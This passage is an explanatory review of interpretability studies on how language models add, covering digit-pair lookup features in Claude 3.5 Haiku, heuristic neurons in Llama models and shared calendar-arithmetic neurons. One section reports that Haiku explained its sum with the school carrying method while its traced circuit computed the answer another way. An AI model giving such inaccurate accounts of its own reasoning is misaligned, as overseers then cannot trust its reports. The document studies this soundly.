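# Do shared lookup tables for arithmetic in language models amount to a world model or a reused heuristic?

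## What are the two pictures of a shared lookup table?

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Many models learn to complete "36+59=" with 95 by training on large amounts of text, without anyone programming them to add. Part of how they do it resembles a memorised addition table. One unit inside such a model becomes active when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

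Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described this unit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They also found the unit active in ordinary documents, many of which contained no sums. In one, the "6 and 9 gives 5" unit was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

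On the *unified arithmetic* picture, the language model has one coherent model of addition, which includes the table entries, and uses it for both sums and citations. On the *shared heuristic* picture, it has a set of shortcuts for finding final digits that happen to be useful for many kinds of text. Choosing between these pictures is a small and unusually checkable case of a larger dispute over whether language models contain "world models", which are, loosely, internal structures that mirror the relations in some domain and that the system uses.

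### Neurons, features and interventions

A model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. In each layer, attention heads move information from one token to another. The layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, converts that sum into another number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the token's list in proportion to the activation.

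Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce what the neurons do, using 30 million substitute units, only a few of which are active at any moment. These units are examples of *features*, which are directions or units in a model's internal activity that respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as "this number ends in 9". A *lookup-table feature* responds to one combination of properties of the operands (the numbers to be added) and promotes the matching property of the sum.

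The substitute network copies the original imperfectly, and its makers estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The "6 and 9" feature comes from that quarter. Lindsey and colleagues offer such cases as proof that a mechanism exists somewhere in the model, without claiming to know how typical it is.

Even a readable feature could be active whenever a 5 is due without helping to produce it. Researchers test for this with an *intervention*, in which they change a unit's activity while the model runs and observe the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and features for Texas are active while it computes the answer. When the researchers replaced those features with features for California, the answer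 changed to Sacramento. Similarly, in the *Polymer* reference, replacing the "6 and 9" entry with a "9 and 9" entry moved the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, so the entry has a causal role in dating the journal. A common variant, activation patching, copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what that activity causes.

### Tables, algorithms and heuristics

A lookup table stores each answer under a key, where it can be read off directly, and no entry depends on any other. An algorithm computes the answer by steps that work for every input of the right kind. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and allowing both numbers one more digit multiplies its size by a hundred. Longhand addition needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length.

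Longhand addition thus contains a lookup table, so a digit-pair table inside a language model doesn't by itself show that the model lacks an algorithm. That depends on whether something in the model organises and uses the entries. Anthropic's researchers had considered both a giant memorised table and the longhand method as explanations for how a model adds 36 and 59, but found neither. The model estimates the sum roughly and calculates its last digit exactly, in parallel, then combines the two results to get 95.

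Many researchers call such a piece a *heuristic*, meaning a rule that gives right answers on a limited range of inputs and does not derive from a principle shared with other rules. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. The rule worked well on similar photographs, although it used no information about the skin.

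A *bag of heuristics* is a large collection of such rules whose separate contributions add up to an answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied the term to arithmetic after examining single neurons in four language models. They treat a neuron as a stored entry, with a key (the input pattern that activates it) and a value (the output tokens it promotes). One neuron, for instance, promotes results between 150 and 180 in subtraction, so it adds a little support for 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Many small contributions like this are together enough to make 158 the output. Nikankin and colleagues place the method somewhere between an algorithm and memorising whole sums.

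"6 and 9 gives 5" is an odd heuristic, though, because it never fails within its narrow range. It covers only one pair of final digits and gives only one digit of the answer, but any whole number ending in 6 plus any whole number ending in 9 ends in 5. The ruler rule, by contrast, holds only by accident in one photograph collection. Whether the entry counts as a heuristic therefore depends on the other half of the definition, which is whether "6 and 9 gives 5" and "6 and 8 gives 4" have a common source in the model or are merely separate entries.

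### What each picture predicts

Both pictures assume that different contexts share neurons, so finding such overlap doesn't favor either one. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. They call these heuristic neurons throughout the paper, treating a neuron as something that can be both shared and heuristic. The two pictures make different predictions about what happens when something goes wrong or when the input changes.

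Suppose an experimenter disables the entry "6 and 9 gives 5". Both pictures imply errors in every kind of text that relies on the entry, but they differ on what happens to neighbouring entries. In a coherent model of addition, 6+9 is related to 6+8 and 5+9 because it is one more than each. The damage should then either spread to those neighbours, which depend on the same structure, or do little harm, because the structure can supply the missing fact. If the entries are separate shortcuts, only pairs ending in 6 and 9 should go wrong.

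An isolated error would not quite settle the matter, since a child who knows how to add but has forgotten one fact, and has no time to work it out, would make the same error. The existing evidence is also less fine-grained than the thought experiment. When Nikankin and colleagues silenced all the neurons of one heuristic type, average accuracy fell by 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fit the type, and fell less on other problems. This local damage is what we would expect from a shared heuristic. The damage was only partial, which they attribute in part to other heuristics that still support the right answer. A type such as "the first number is even" covers far more than one entry of a digit table, so the experiment provides little evidence about how 6+9 relates to 6+8.

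A model with a single grasp of addition should be able to add numbers in a new notation, such as "thirty-six" and "fifty-nine", once it has worked out which numbers the words stand for. If it fails, the fault should lie in reading the words or passing the numbers on. A model that relies on shortcuts triggered by particular surface patterns should succeed in some notations and fail in others, and there may be no intact adding machinery behind the failures.

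Real models often fail when arithmetic problems are written in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The paper also measured how strongly each problem in words engaged the units that the model uses for digits. Models almost always answered wrongly when a problem barely engaged those units. They were correct more often when a problem did engage them, though far from always.

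That result is consistent with both pictures. If the unified picture is right, the adding machinery is sound, but input in words often doesn't reach it. If the heuristic picture is right, the model has shortcuts for digits that it sometimes also uses for words. de Varda and colleagues warn that knowing which units two formats share does not reveal what those units compute.

Naganna and colleagues come closer to a test by using activation patching. They took sums that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions in Llama-3-8B, while copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit,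 not from a separate circuit for each format. That seems right but incomplete, because the copied activity may already have contained much of the answer. The successful run had the same two numbers, and the copied neurons sit in the later layers, where the model is already forming its answer. The result shows that the last stages of the model can use the right activity whatever the format, but it doesn't explain why the failed run did not produce that activity.

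**Longer numbers.** Someone who knows longhand addition can add ten-digit numbers using the same hundred single-digit facts they use for two-digit numbers. A model with unified arithmetic should also be able to add longer numbers, at least for a few digits beyond those in its training. A bag of heuristics should fail near the edge of its training range, because a unit for "something near 36 plus something near 60" doesn't help with a sum in the tens of thousands. The model might still get the last digit right, since 6 and 9 give 5 at any length, but it would have no similar shortcut for the middle digits.

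*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports the second pattern in a small Llama model with extra training on arithmetic. The model's accuracy collapsed when the numbers had more digits. The paper notes that longer numbers test two abilities at once, representing the numeral and applying the procedure to it, so a collapse alone does not show which one failed.

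### Who leans which way

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model's internal computations as "highly abstract" and as generalising across disparate contexts. One of their main examples is an addition feature that is also active in journal references. Nikankin and colleagues emphasise that the model has no overall plan and instead uses simple, unrelated rules in no particular order.

Two popular accounts from 2025 extend the second view. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell argues that we still lack strong evidence for abstract world models in language models, and that large collections of narrow rules may explain much of their success in both arithmetic and board games. She expects such systems to be brittle in sufficiently novel situations, though she adds that people probably also use a mix of abstract models and heuristics. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI,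 Mount a Comeback* describes the heuristics as disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict each other. Its main example is a model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in Manhattan, but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A consistent street map would have let it route around the blocked streets.

The two research groups disagree less than this comparison suggests. Lindsey and colleagues also call the parallel paths for 36+59 heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues used only bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", so their experiments could not show whether the same neurons also help work out the dates of journal volumes. They also allow that models which read numbers one digit at a time might give a different result. Roughly, Lindsey and colleagues asked where the model uses this machinery, while Nikankin and colleagues asked what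 it is made of, and machinery used in many different contexts could still consist of unrelated pieces.

The answer affects whether we can predict which unfamiliar inputs a model will get wrong, and whether a fix made in one context, such as plain sums, will also work in tables, citations and code.

Researchers and commentators have in effect proposed three criteria for telling a model of addition from a shortcut. The first, breadth of reuse, is the easiest to observe, and the *Polymer* case shows it, but a widely used shortcut would have it too. The second is common structure among the entries, which means that one rule produces "6 and 9 gives 5" along with the entries for the other ninety-nine digit pairs. Checking for this requires looking at how the model stores them. The third is generalisation, or success on numbers and notations that the model has not encountered. This is what people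 usually want from an understanding of addition, but it is also the hardest to test cleanly, since a model can fail to read a number before it starts adding.

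## How does a language model add with a table of digit pairs?

The most detailed description of the mechanism comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which follows the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completes a single sum, "calc: 36+59=", with 95. The model gets sums of this size right every time, so the experiment was only about how it adds.

### From neurons to a diagram

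The researchers' substitute network is a *transcoder*, which receives the same input as a model's MLP layers and learns to reproduce their output. In the cross-layer version used here, a feature reads a token's list of numbers at one layer and can write to every later layer, so one feature can replace an operation that the model repeats several times. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large numbers of active features. In the largest version for Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features were active on an average token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

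For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. Each line between two nodes is labeled with how much the first adds to the second, calculated as the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight. The contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input, but only because of two simplifications. The researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed as unexplained "error" nodes, and they hold fixed how much each attention head attends to each token. Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show that information about the 6 and the 9 reached the equals sign, but not why the attention heads moved it there.

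A full graph is too large to read, so an automatic step removes the weakest nodes, typically nine in ten. This loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand and treat the result as a hypothesis about the original model to check with interventions.

Researchers can test an arithmetic feature on every case, which is impossible in most subjects. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99. For each feature they drew an *operand plot*, a square grid with one operand along each side, coloured by how active the feature is at the equals sign. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. The "6 and 9" feature appears as a regular lattice of points, one for each pair of numbers ending in those digits.

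When the researchers looked only at ordinary documents, they mistook a "6 and 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, since a 5 usually came next. They used these plots to correct the mistake, because a true "sum ends in 5" feature would also respond to 7+8 and 1+4. No such complete check exists for journal citations or astronomical tables.

### Two paths to 95

Features on each operand represent its exact value, last digit and rough size. Attention heads carry this information to the equals sign, where the computation splits into separate paths.

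The *magnitude path* has its own lookup table, with entries for approximate values. A feature for "add something near 57" feeds a lookup-table feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". Each label gives the middle of a range, so 59 counts as near both 57 and 60.

The *ones-digit path* is exact. A feature for "ends in 9" activates "add something ending in 9", which combines with the matching information about the 6 to activate the digit-pair entry "6 and 9". The entry activates "the sum ends in 5". Both paths then feed features for sums ending in 95, and these, together with the earlier features, make 95 the most probable output. (Ameisen and colleagues also separate a path of moderate precision from the roughest one. Both estimate size, so the magnitude path here includes them.)

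To test the diagram, the researchers reversed the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" suppressed the whole ones-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 matches the last digit of 9+9, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, while 6+6 ends in 2. The researchers warn against reading much into such coincidences. The more telling result is that both wrong answers kept the correct tens digit. Reversing the features for rough size instead weakened the magnitude path but not the ones-digit path.

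These interventions are crude. They change several features together, at whichever layers produce the largest effect, and often have to push a feature well below zero to change the answer. The method also nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next, so some agreement with the graph is expected. The real test is the later effects, including the change in the answer, and for this sum they largely matched the graph.

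**Why there are table entries at all.** A feature of this kind adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose we want one feature that detects "the sum is 5" directly from the operands. Let $g(a)$ be what the first operand contributes and $h(b)$ what the second contributes, with the feature active when the total is positive. Then

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)].$$

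If the feature responds to both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive too. The feature must then also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, which is an error. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It means no feature can detect a sum without an intermediate step.

In Haiku, the lookup-table features provide that step. Features for "6 and 9" and "7 and 8" each cover a narrow case, and both feed the features that promote a final 5. So the table has separate entries partly because of what the network is built from, and we can't tell from them whether the model learned a more general rule.

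### Why two partial answers are enough

The model needs both paths to find the answer. The magnitude path gives an estimate, and the ones-digit path gives the last digit. The model's answer is the number closest to the estimate that ends in that digit.

Let $S$ be the true sum and $E$ the estimate. The numbers with the same last digit as $S$ are $S$ itself, $S \pm 10$, $S \pm 20$ and so on. Since they are ten apart, $S$ is the nearest of them to $E$ exactly when

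$$|E - S| < 5.$$

An error of exactly 5 produces a tie. If the error is between 5 and 15, the answer is wrong by exactly ten. For 36+59, where the last digit is 5, this gives:

| Estimate | Distance to 85 | Distance to 95 | Distance to 105 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| 99 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 95 |
| 89 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 85 |
| 101 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 105 |

Each path in the traced circuit raises the scores of certain answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. No part of the circuit searches for the nearest number. Suppose the magnitude path subtracts one point for each unit of distance from 92, and the ones-digit path adds a bonus to every number ending in 5. Then 92 scores 0 and 95 scores the bonus minus 3, so the model outputs 95 only if the bonus is more than 3. The nearest-number rule describes what happens when the ones-digit bonus is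 large enough to outweigh the magnitude path's penalty.

When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "6 and 9" entry, the model's prediction spread over a range of about 5 numbers. This result fits the description above well, because the magnitude path alone should produce roughly that range, which is narrow enough for the ones digit to determine the sum.

The magnitude path needs no separate carry step because it estimates the whole sum, including the ones. In school addition, the tens column of 36+59 gives 3+5=8, and a 1 carried from the ones column makes it 9. A good estimate of the whole sum is already near 95. For 36+52, which has the same tens digits but no carry, a good estimate is near 88.

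The estimate must therefore be more precise than the tens digits alone allow. Tens digits of 3 and 5 place the sum only between 80 and 98. A final digit of 5 then leaves both 85 and 95 possible, and choosing between them is the same problem as deciding whether to carry. Features such as "near 36" and "near 60" avoid this problem because their ranges aren't tied to the boundaries between decades. Rounding each operand to the nearest multiple of five would be enough, since each whole number would be off by at most 2 and the total by at most 4.

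This is also where the economy comes from. There are 100 ordered pairs of final digits, or 55 if 6+9 and 9+6 count as one, and Lindsey and colleagues found that the "6 and 9" feature does respond to both orders. Each ordered pair covers 100 of the 10,000 sums. An idealised adder that rounded to multiples of five would need another 441 entries for the rough sizes, so about 540 entries would do the work of 10,000. (Haiku's features overlap and duplicate one another, so this is not a count of what is in the model.)

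If a model adds this way, its typical mistake should be to get the last digit right but miss the answer by ten. Haiku makes no mistakes on these sums, so it can't be used to test this prediction. Ameisen and colleagues also examined a smaller research model with 18 layers, which has similar but less precise features and gets 98.6% of the sums right. They suggest that this imprecision may explain its errors. Sorting those errors by size would be a simple way to test the prediction.

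Repeated errors of exactly ten would not prove the nearest-number account, because a fault in a group of neurons that handles the tens digit could also turn 95 into 85. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of how Llama-3-8B adds, cites work by Levy and Geva that found separate groups of neurons for each decimal place and used them to explain typical single-digit mistakes. The nearest-number account makes the narrower prediction that errors of ten cluster where the estimate is poor, and that the tens digit is off by one far more often than by several.

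Other models do seem to track carries. *Addition in Four Movements* lists earlier reports of attention heads that route carries, and of layers that first sum the columns and then pass the carries along. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined language models adding several numbers at once. The models' internal activity forms a cluster for each output digit, and each cluster divides further by the carry from the column to the right. The carry can therefore be read from the activity, but this doesn't show that the model computes with it. With several operands the carry can also be larger than 1, so the task is harder than 36+59. The circuit in Haiku shows that a model can add two-digit numbers without an explicit carry, but other models or longer sums may well need one.

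### The same question asked of single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied the original neurons of four openly available models, rather than a substitute network: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts had two operands between 0 and 300 and one of the four basic operations, as in "226 − 68 =". Both Llama models got 97% of the additions right, compared with 30% for Pythia and 23% for GPT-J. To search for the mechanism, they used only prompts that a model answered correctly.

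The researchers began with activation patching to find out which parts of the model matter. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's activity with its activity from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. In Llama3-8B, a handful of attention heads mattered, each copying one operand or the operation sign to the final position. Most of the remaining effect came from the MLP layers in the second half of the model. A simple classifier could extract the correct answer from the model's activity only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. When the researchers kept only the circuit made up of these heads and MLP layers and replaced everything else with average activity, it still accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

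Patching single neurons showed that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the answers, or about 3,200 for each operation across 16 layers. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for an operation were unique to it.

To find out what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activity against the two operands, as Ameisen and colleagues later did for features. From the recurring shapes they drew up five families of heuristic:

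- *Range*: an operand or the result lies in some interval, such as a result between 150 and 180.
- *Modulo*: an operand or the result leaves a particular remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- *Digit pattern*: an operand or the result fits a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the ones place.
- *Identical operands*: both numbers are the same. In subtraction, neurons of this family promote 0.
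- *Multiple results*: the neuron promotes between two and four unrelated answers. This family occurs only in division.

An automatic procedure then sorted the neurons by heuristic. If a heuristic applies to 500 prompts, for example, the procedure finds the 500 prompts on which a neuron is most active and checks how many are the same. For neurons that promote answers directly, it also considers how strongly they support the correct one. An overlap of 60% counts as a match, and 91% of the important neurons matched at least one heuristic. This test is lenient, since a neuron can match several heuristics and miss up to 40% of the cases for each. The researchers acknowledge that the families reflect patterns that people find easy to recognise.

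Two experiments tested whether the heuristics cause the answers. The first, described earlier, silenced one heuristic type at a time and lowered accuracy more on problems that fit the type than on others. In the second, the researchers started from a single problem, worked out which heuristics should apply to it, and silenced the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. In Pythia, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy on previously correct problems close to zero at every training stage examined.

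The second result is stronger because it shows that a description such as "result between 150 and 180" predicts which problems a neuron matters for.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 problems Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong, to test whether it fails when it has too few heuristics to draw on. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The failures therefore come from heuristics that apply inconsistently or support the answer too weakly. For example, a neuron for even first operands may be active on most even numbers but not on 226. Similarly, numbers ending in 6 and 9 always add to a number ending in 5, but a neuron that represents this fact can still be inactive on some of those sums.

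### A bag or a graph?

In both accounts, many partial contributions work in parallel, some about rough size and others about exact remainders or digits, and no single unit computes the sum. Ameisen and colleagues equate the earlier study's operand and result neurons with their own "add" and "sum" features. They say the model uses several intermediate heuristics "rather than a coherent procedural program".

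Nikankin and colleagues call the combination of heuristics unordered, but Ameisen and colleagues found an order in which operand features feed lookup-table features, these feed rough or partial sums, and the partial sums combine into more exact ones. They propose "Graph of Heuristics" as a better name. The disagreement partly reflects the tools used, since silencing a neuron shows whether it matters, while an attribution graph shows what it receives and where its output goes.

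The digit-pair table appears only in the Anthropic account. None of the five families covers a particular pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9. Except for the one for identical operands, each describes a single operand or the result. A neuron that responded only to 6 and 9 would therefore not have matched any family. Such neurons may also be less useful in the Llama models. Their neurons multiply two weighted sums, so the parallelogram constraint doesn't apply to them in the same way, and a table that looks distinct in Haiku's transcoder might be less distinct in a model with a different architecture.

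Other researchers have found more order in the neurons than the word "bag" implies. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) used a statistical score to select the neurons whose activity best distinguishes the digits at each decimal place. It reports separate circuits for the separate places across a wide range of models, and concludes that arithmetic in these models is structured and compositional, not merely heuristic. The researchers specified the digit positions in advance, so the selection could not have revealed neurons organised in some other way. Haiku's circuit only partly fits this scheme, because it has a dedicated path for the ones digit but gets the tens digit from the estimate. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) goes further and describes a single geometric method in GPT-J, one of the four models in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics.

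The graph modestly favours unified arithmetic over a shared heuristic. The entries for 6+9 and 7+8 feed the same "ends in 5" features, so they are connected. But this doesn't show that the entries come from a common source, because the model could have learned each sum separately and still linked both to the same features.

### How the model explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36+59 in one word. After it answered 95, they asked for a brief explanation of how it got there. Haiku described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone, including the rough estimate that its explanation left out.

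Anthropic attributes the mismatch to two kinds of learning. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, which mostly describe carrying. It learns to produce sums directly because training rewards right answers, whatever internal steps lead to them, so its explanation need not match its computation.

The reply is therefore poor evidence about the circuit. The traced circuit does not support the reply's account of using place value and carrying for this sum, which would be strong evidence for unified arithmetic if it were true. The reply is right that the circuit uses the fact about 6 and 9, but wrong about what the circuit does next.

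Haiku may still be able to carry. The method in its reply is correct, and a model that writes out its working can use each written step as input for the next, which is a different computation from producing 95 at once. The attribution graph is also incomplete, so it could omit a faint carry signal that the transcoder failed to copy. This single exchange about one sum shows only that a model can state the rule connecting the entries of its table while producing the answer by another route.

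## In how many contexts is the same machinery used?

A model can reuse its adding machinery in two ways. In *input reuse*, many kinds of text activate the same internal units. For example, sums and journal references can both use the "6 and 9" entry. In *output reuse*, different later computations use the result from the same units, so the 9 from 4+5 can be the final answer in one prompt and a number to multiply in another. The evidence comes from a few studies of different models, and the studies vary a lot in how much sharing they demonstrate.

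### One table entry in ordinary documents

Lindsey and colleagues looked at ordinary documents that activate Haiku's "6 and 9" feature and checked what the model had to predict next. Often there was reason to expect a number ending in 5 because the prediction involved adding 6 and 9.

One document was a table of astronomical measurements, full of scanning errors that had turned digits into letters. Earlier measuring periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. The table has no explicit instruction to add, so the model has to work out the usual duration from earlier rows and add it to the new starting time.

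Another context was a table of monthly revenue and costs, where the cost rises from $26,880 to $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a steady increase of $8,970, although the last two steps in the column are $8,940. With either step, the thousands go from 26 to 35. The "6 and 9" entry fits if the model treats the increase as roughly 9 thousand, since 26+9=35. If that reading is right, the model uses the same entry for the leading part of a long number as well as for final digits.

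The *Polymer* citation is the most detailed example. The attribution graph for the predicted year contains five recognisable features from the circuit for simple sums. They combine with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals dating from around 1960 and one for journals whose founding year ends in 0. The model therefore predicts the year using several parts of that circuit and knowledge about the journal that the text doesn't supply.

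Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the table entry used in this citation. This had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it also weakened the sum and output features that depend on the entry, and together these effects changed the prediction. Swapping the entry for "9 and 9" gave better evidence. Damaging almost any useful part of a circuit can spoil an answer, but the swap changed only the final digit of the year, from 1995 to 1998, as the table predicts for 9+9.

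These examples show that input reuse happens, but not how common it is. The researchers selected the documents themselves. They call such citations relatively common in the datasets they searched, but they don't count how often the active feature coincides with an addition, or how often a text requires 6+9 and the feature is inactive. They performed the swap on only one citation, so the evidence for the two tables is that the feature is active where an addition would help.

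In each document, the model must also recognise that addition is needed and find the two numbers before it can use the table. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this.

### Sums as steps in a longer computation

Lindsey and colleagues found an example of output reuse when they traced how Haiku completes a line of Python code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", with 27. The features for 4+5 normally make 9 the likely next token, which would be wrong here. In the attribution graph, they still promote 9 as the next token, but they also feed into later features that use 9 as an intermediate result in computing 27. Other features respond to the type of expression and favour the route to 27.

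The researchers suggest that this may be a general strategy, in which lookup-table features do the basic sums and features for the context determine which larger circuit uses the results. The graph of a single expression is weak evidence for a general strategy. The entry for 4+5 also differs from the "6 and 9" entry, so the examples don't show both kinds of reuse in any one entry.

Calendar questions allow a more thorough test, because the intermediate sum looks nothing like the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places around a cycle of twelve months.

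Llama was less accurate at adding months, hours and weekdays when the sum passed the end of the cycle. It answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within 12, but only 55% when the sum passed December. For hours on a 24-hour clock, accuracy fell from 100% to 61%, and for weekdays from 95% to 65%. It fell further as the sum went further past the end of the cycle. This suggests that Llama doesn't simply rotate along a circle, since "four months after November" should then be as easy as "four months after January". Rotation was a reasonable guess because earlier research had found that language models arrange months and weekdays in a circle in their internal activity, and that small networks can learn to add on a circle.

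The researchers next looked for where the model combines the two inputs into a sum. They searched the model's activity for a small set of directions, at most 16 out of 4,096, that hold one quantity, such as the starting month. If these are the right directions, copying the activity along them from one question to another should change the answer predictably. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

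In calendar questions, the procedure could swap either the starting point or the offset just before the MLP in layer 18 of 32, and it worked 93% to 99% of the time. Just after that MLP, it could swap the result but could no longer swap either input cleanly, so the two inputs seem to combine in that MLP. Plain sums showed the same pattern less clearly, because swapping a single operand worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

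Feucht and colleagues then copied activity between the two kinds of task. When they copied the activity for "6+8=" into a question about months, they expected the model to answer February, whatever the question was. Copying at layer 18 produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was close to the model's ordinary accuracy on sums of that size.

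The researchers also copied activity in the other direction, from calendar questions into plain sums. With activity from "six months after August", a sum such as 20+31 should produce 14 (6+8). The patched model gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. The researchers suggest that calendar sums are so small that the model never needs to represent their hundreds digit. The patched model never answered with the name of a month. Questions with the same answer also produced different numbers if their sums differed. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced 3 and 15, so the copied activity could not have represented only "March".

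The same method can show why the model got a question wrong. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but copying its activity into a plain addition problem can reveal the correct total of 30. Across the month questions that Llama answered incorrectly, 63% of these interventions produced the correct sum. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

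**Twenty-eight shared neurons.** To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron in the layer 18 MLP writes to the directions that hold the result. For plain addition, 28 neurons passed their threshold, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Sixteen passed it for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. The researchers set the threshold by eye, so the exact count matters less than the results of silencing the neurons, or of silencing everything else in that MLP:

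| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons active in that MLP | The 28 neurons silenced | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain addition, 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The same few neurons matter for all four tasks. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model also contribute.

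Unlike entries such as "6 and 9", each of these neurons responds to sums at regular intervals. One group distinguishes odd from even sums, and others have periods of 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. We can picture each period $T$ as a circle on which a sum $n$ has the angle $2\pi n/T$. With a period of 10, the sums 4, 14 and 24 share an angle, so a position on that circle gives the last digit. One neuron with this period responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June", and is active again for "seventeen hours after 16:00". Llama thus shares base-10 addition across these tasks, but the shared parts don't look like a table with one entry for each pair of digits.

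Feucht and colleagues also used plain sums to locate the directions that encode these angles, then changed the angles in calendar questions. If the model is working on "four months after March", changing the encoded sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. On average the answers moved as expected, but only when they made the new signal ten times as strong as the original. The method worked for most target months with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

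The evidence for weekdays is weaker than for months because the days have no agreed starting number. The copying experiments fit best with Monday as 5, but the experiments with angles worked best with Monday as 2 (counting from Saturday as 0). The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Silencing the 28 neurons doesn't require numbering the days, so it provides better evidence that weekdays use the same machinery.

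Rewording the questions had a large effect even without an intervention. Llama answered 81% of the standard month questions correctly, but only 19% when the question asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. Silencing the 28 neurons reduced the 19% to 13%. When the question was about the time of a flight, Llama normally answered 39% correctly. Accuracy fell to 23% with the 28 neurons silenced, and to 20% when they were the only active neurons in that MLP. For this wording, the remaining neurons seem to matter about as much as the shared ones.

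Llama was also poor at explicit remainder problems, such as finding (6+8) mod 12, which is 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. It did better on calendar questions that require the same operation on sums in the same range. This suggests that the step from 14 to February is tied to the calendar, even though the addition before it is general. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model makes that conversion. They also tested only one model, and they used only questions that count forwards, so we don't know whether questions like "four months before July" use the same neurons.

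### Symbols, word problems and code

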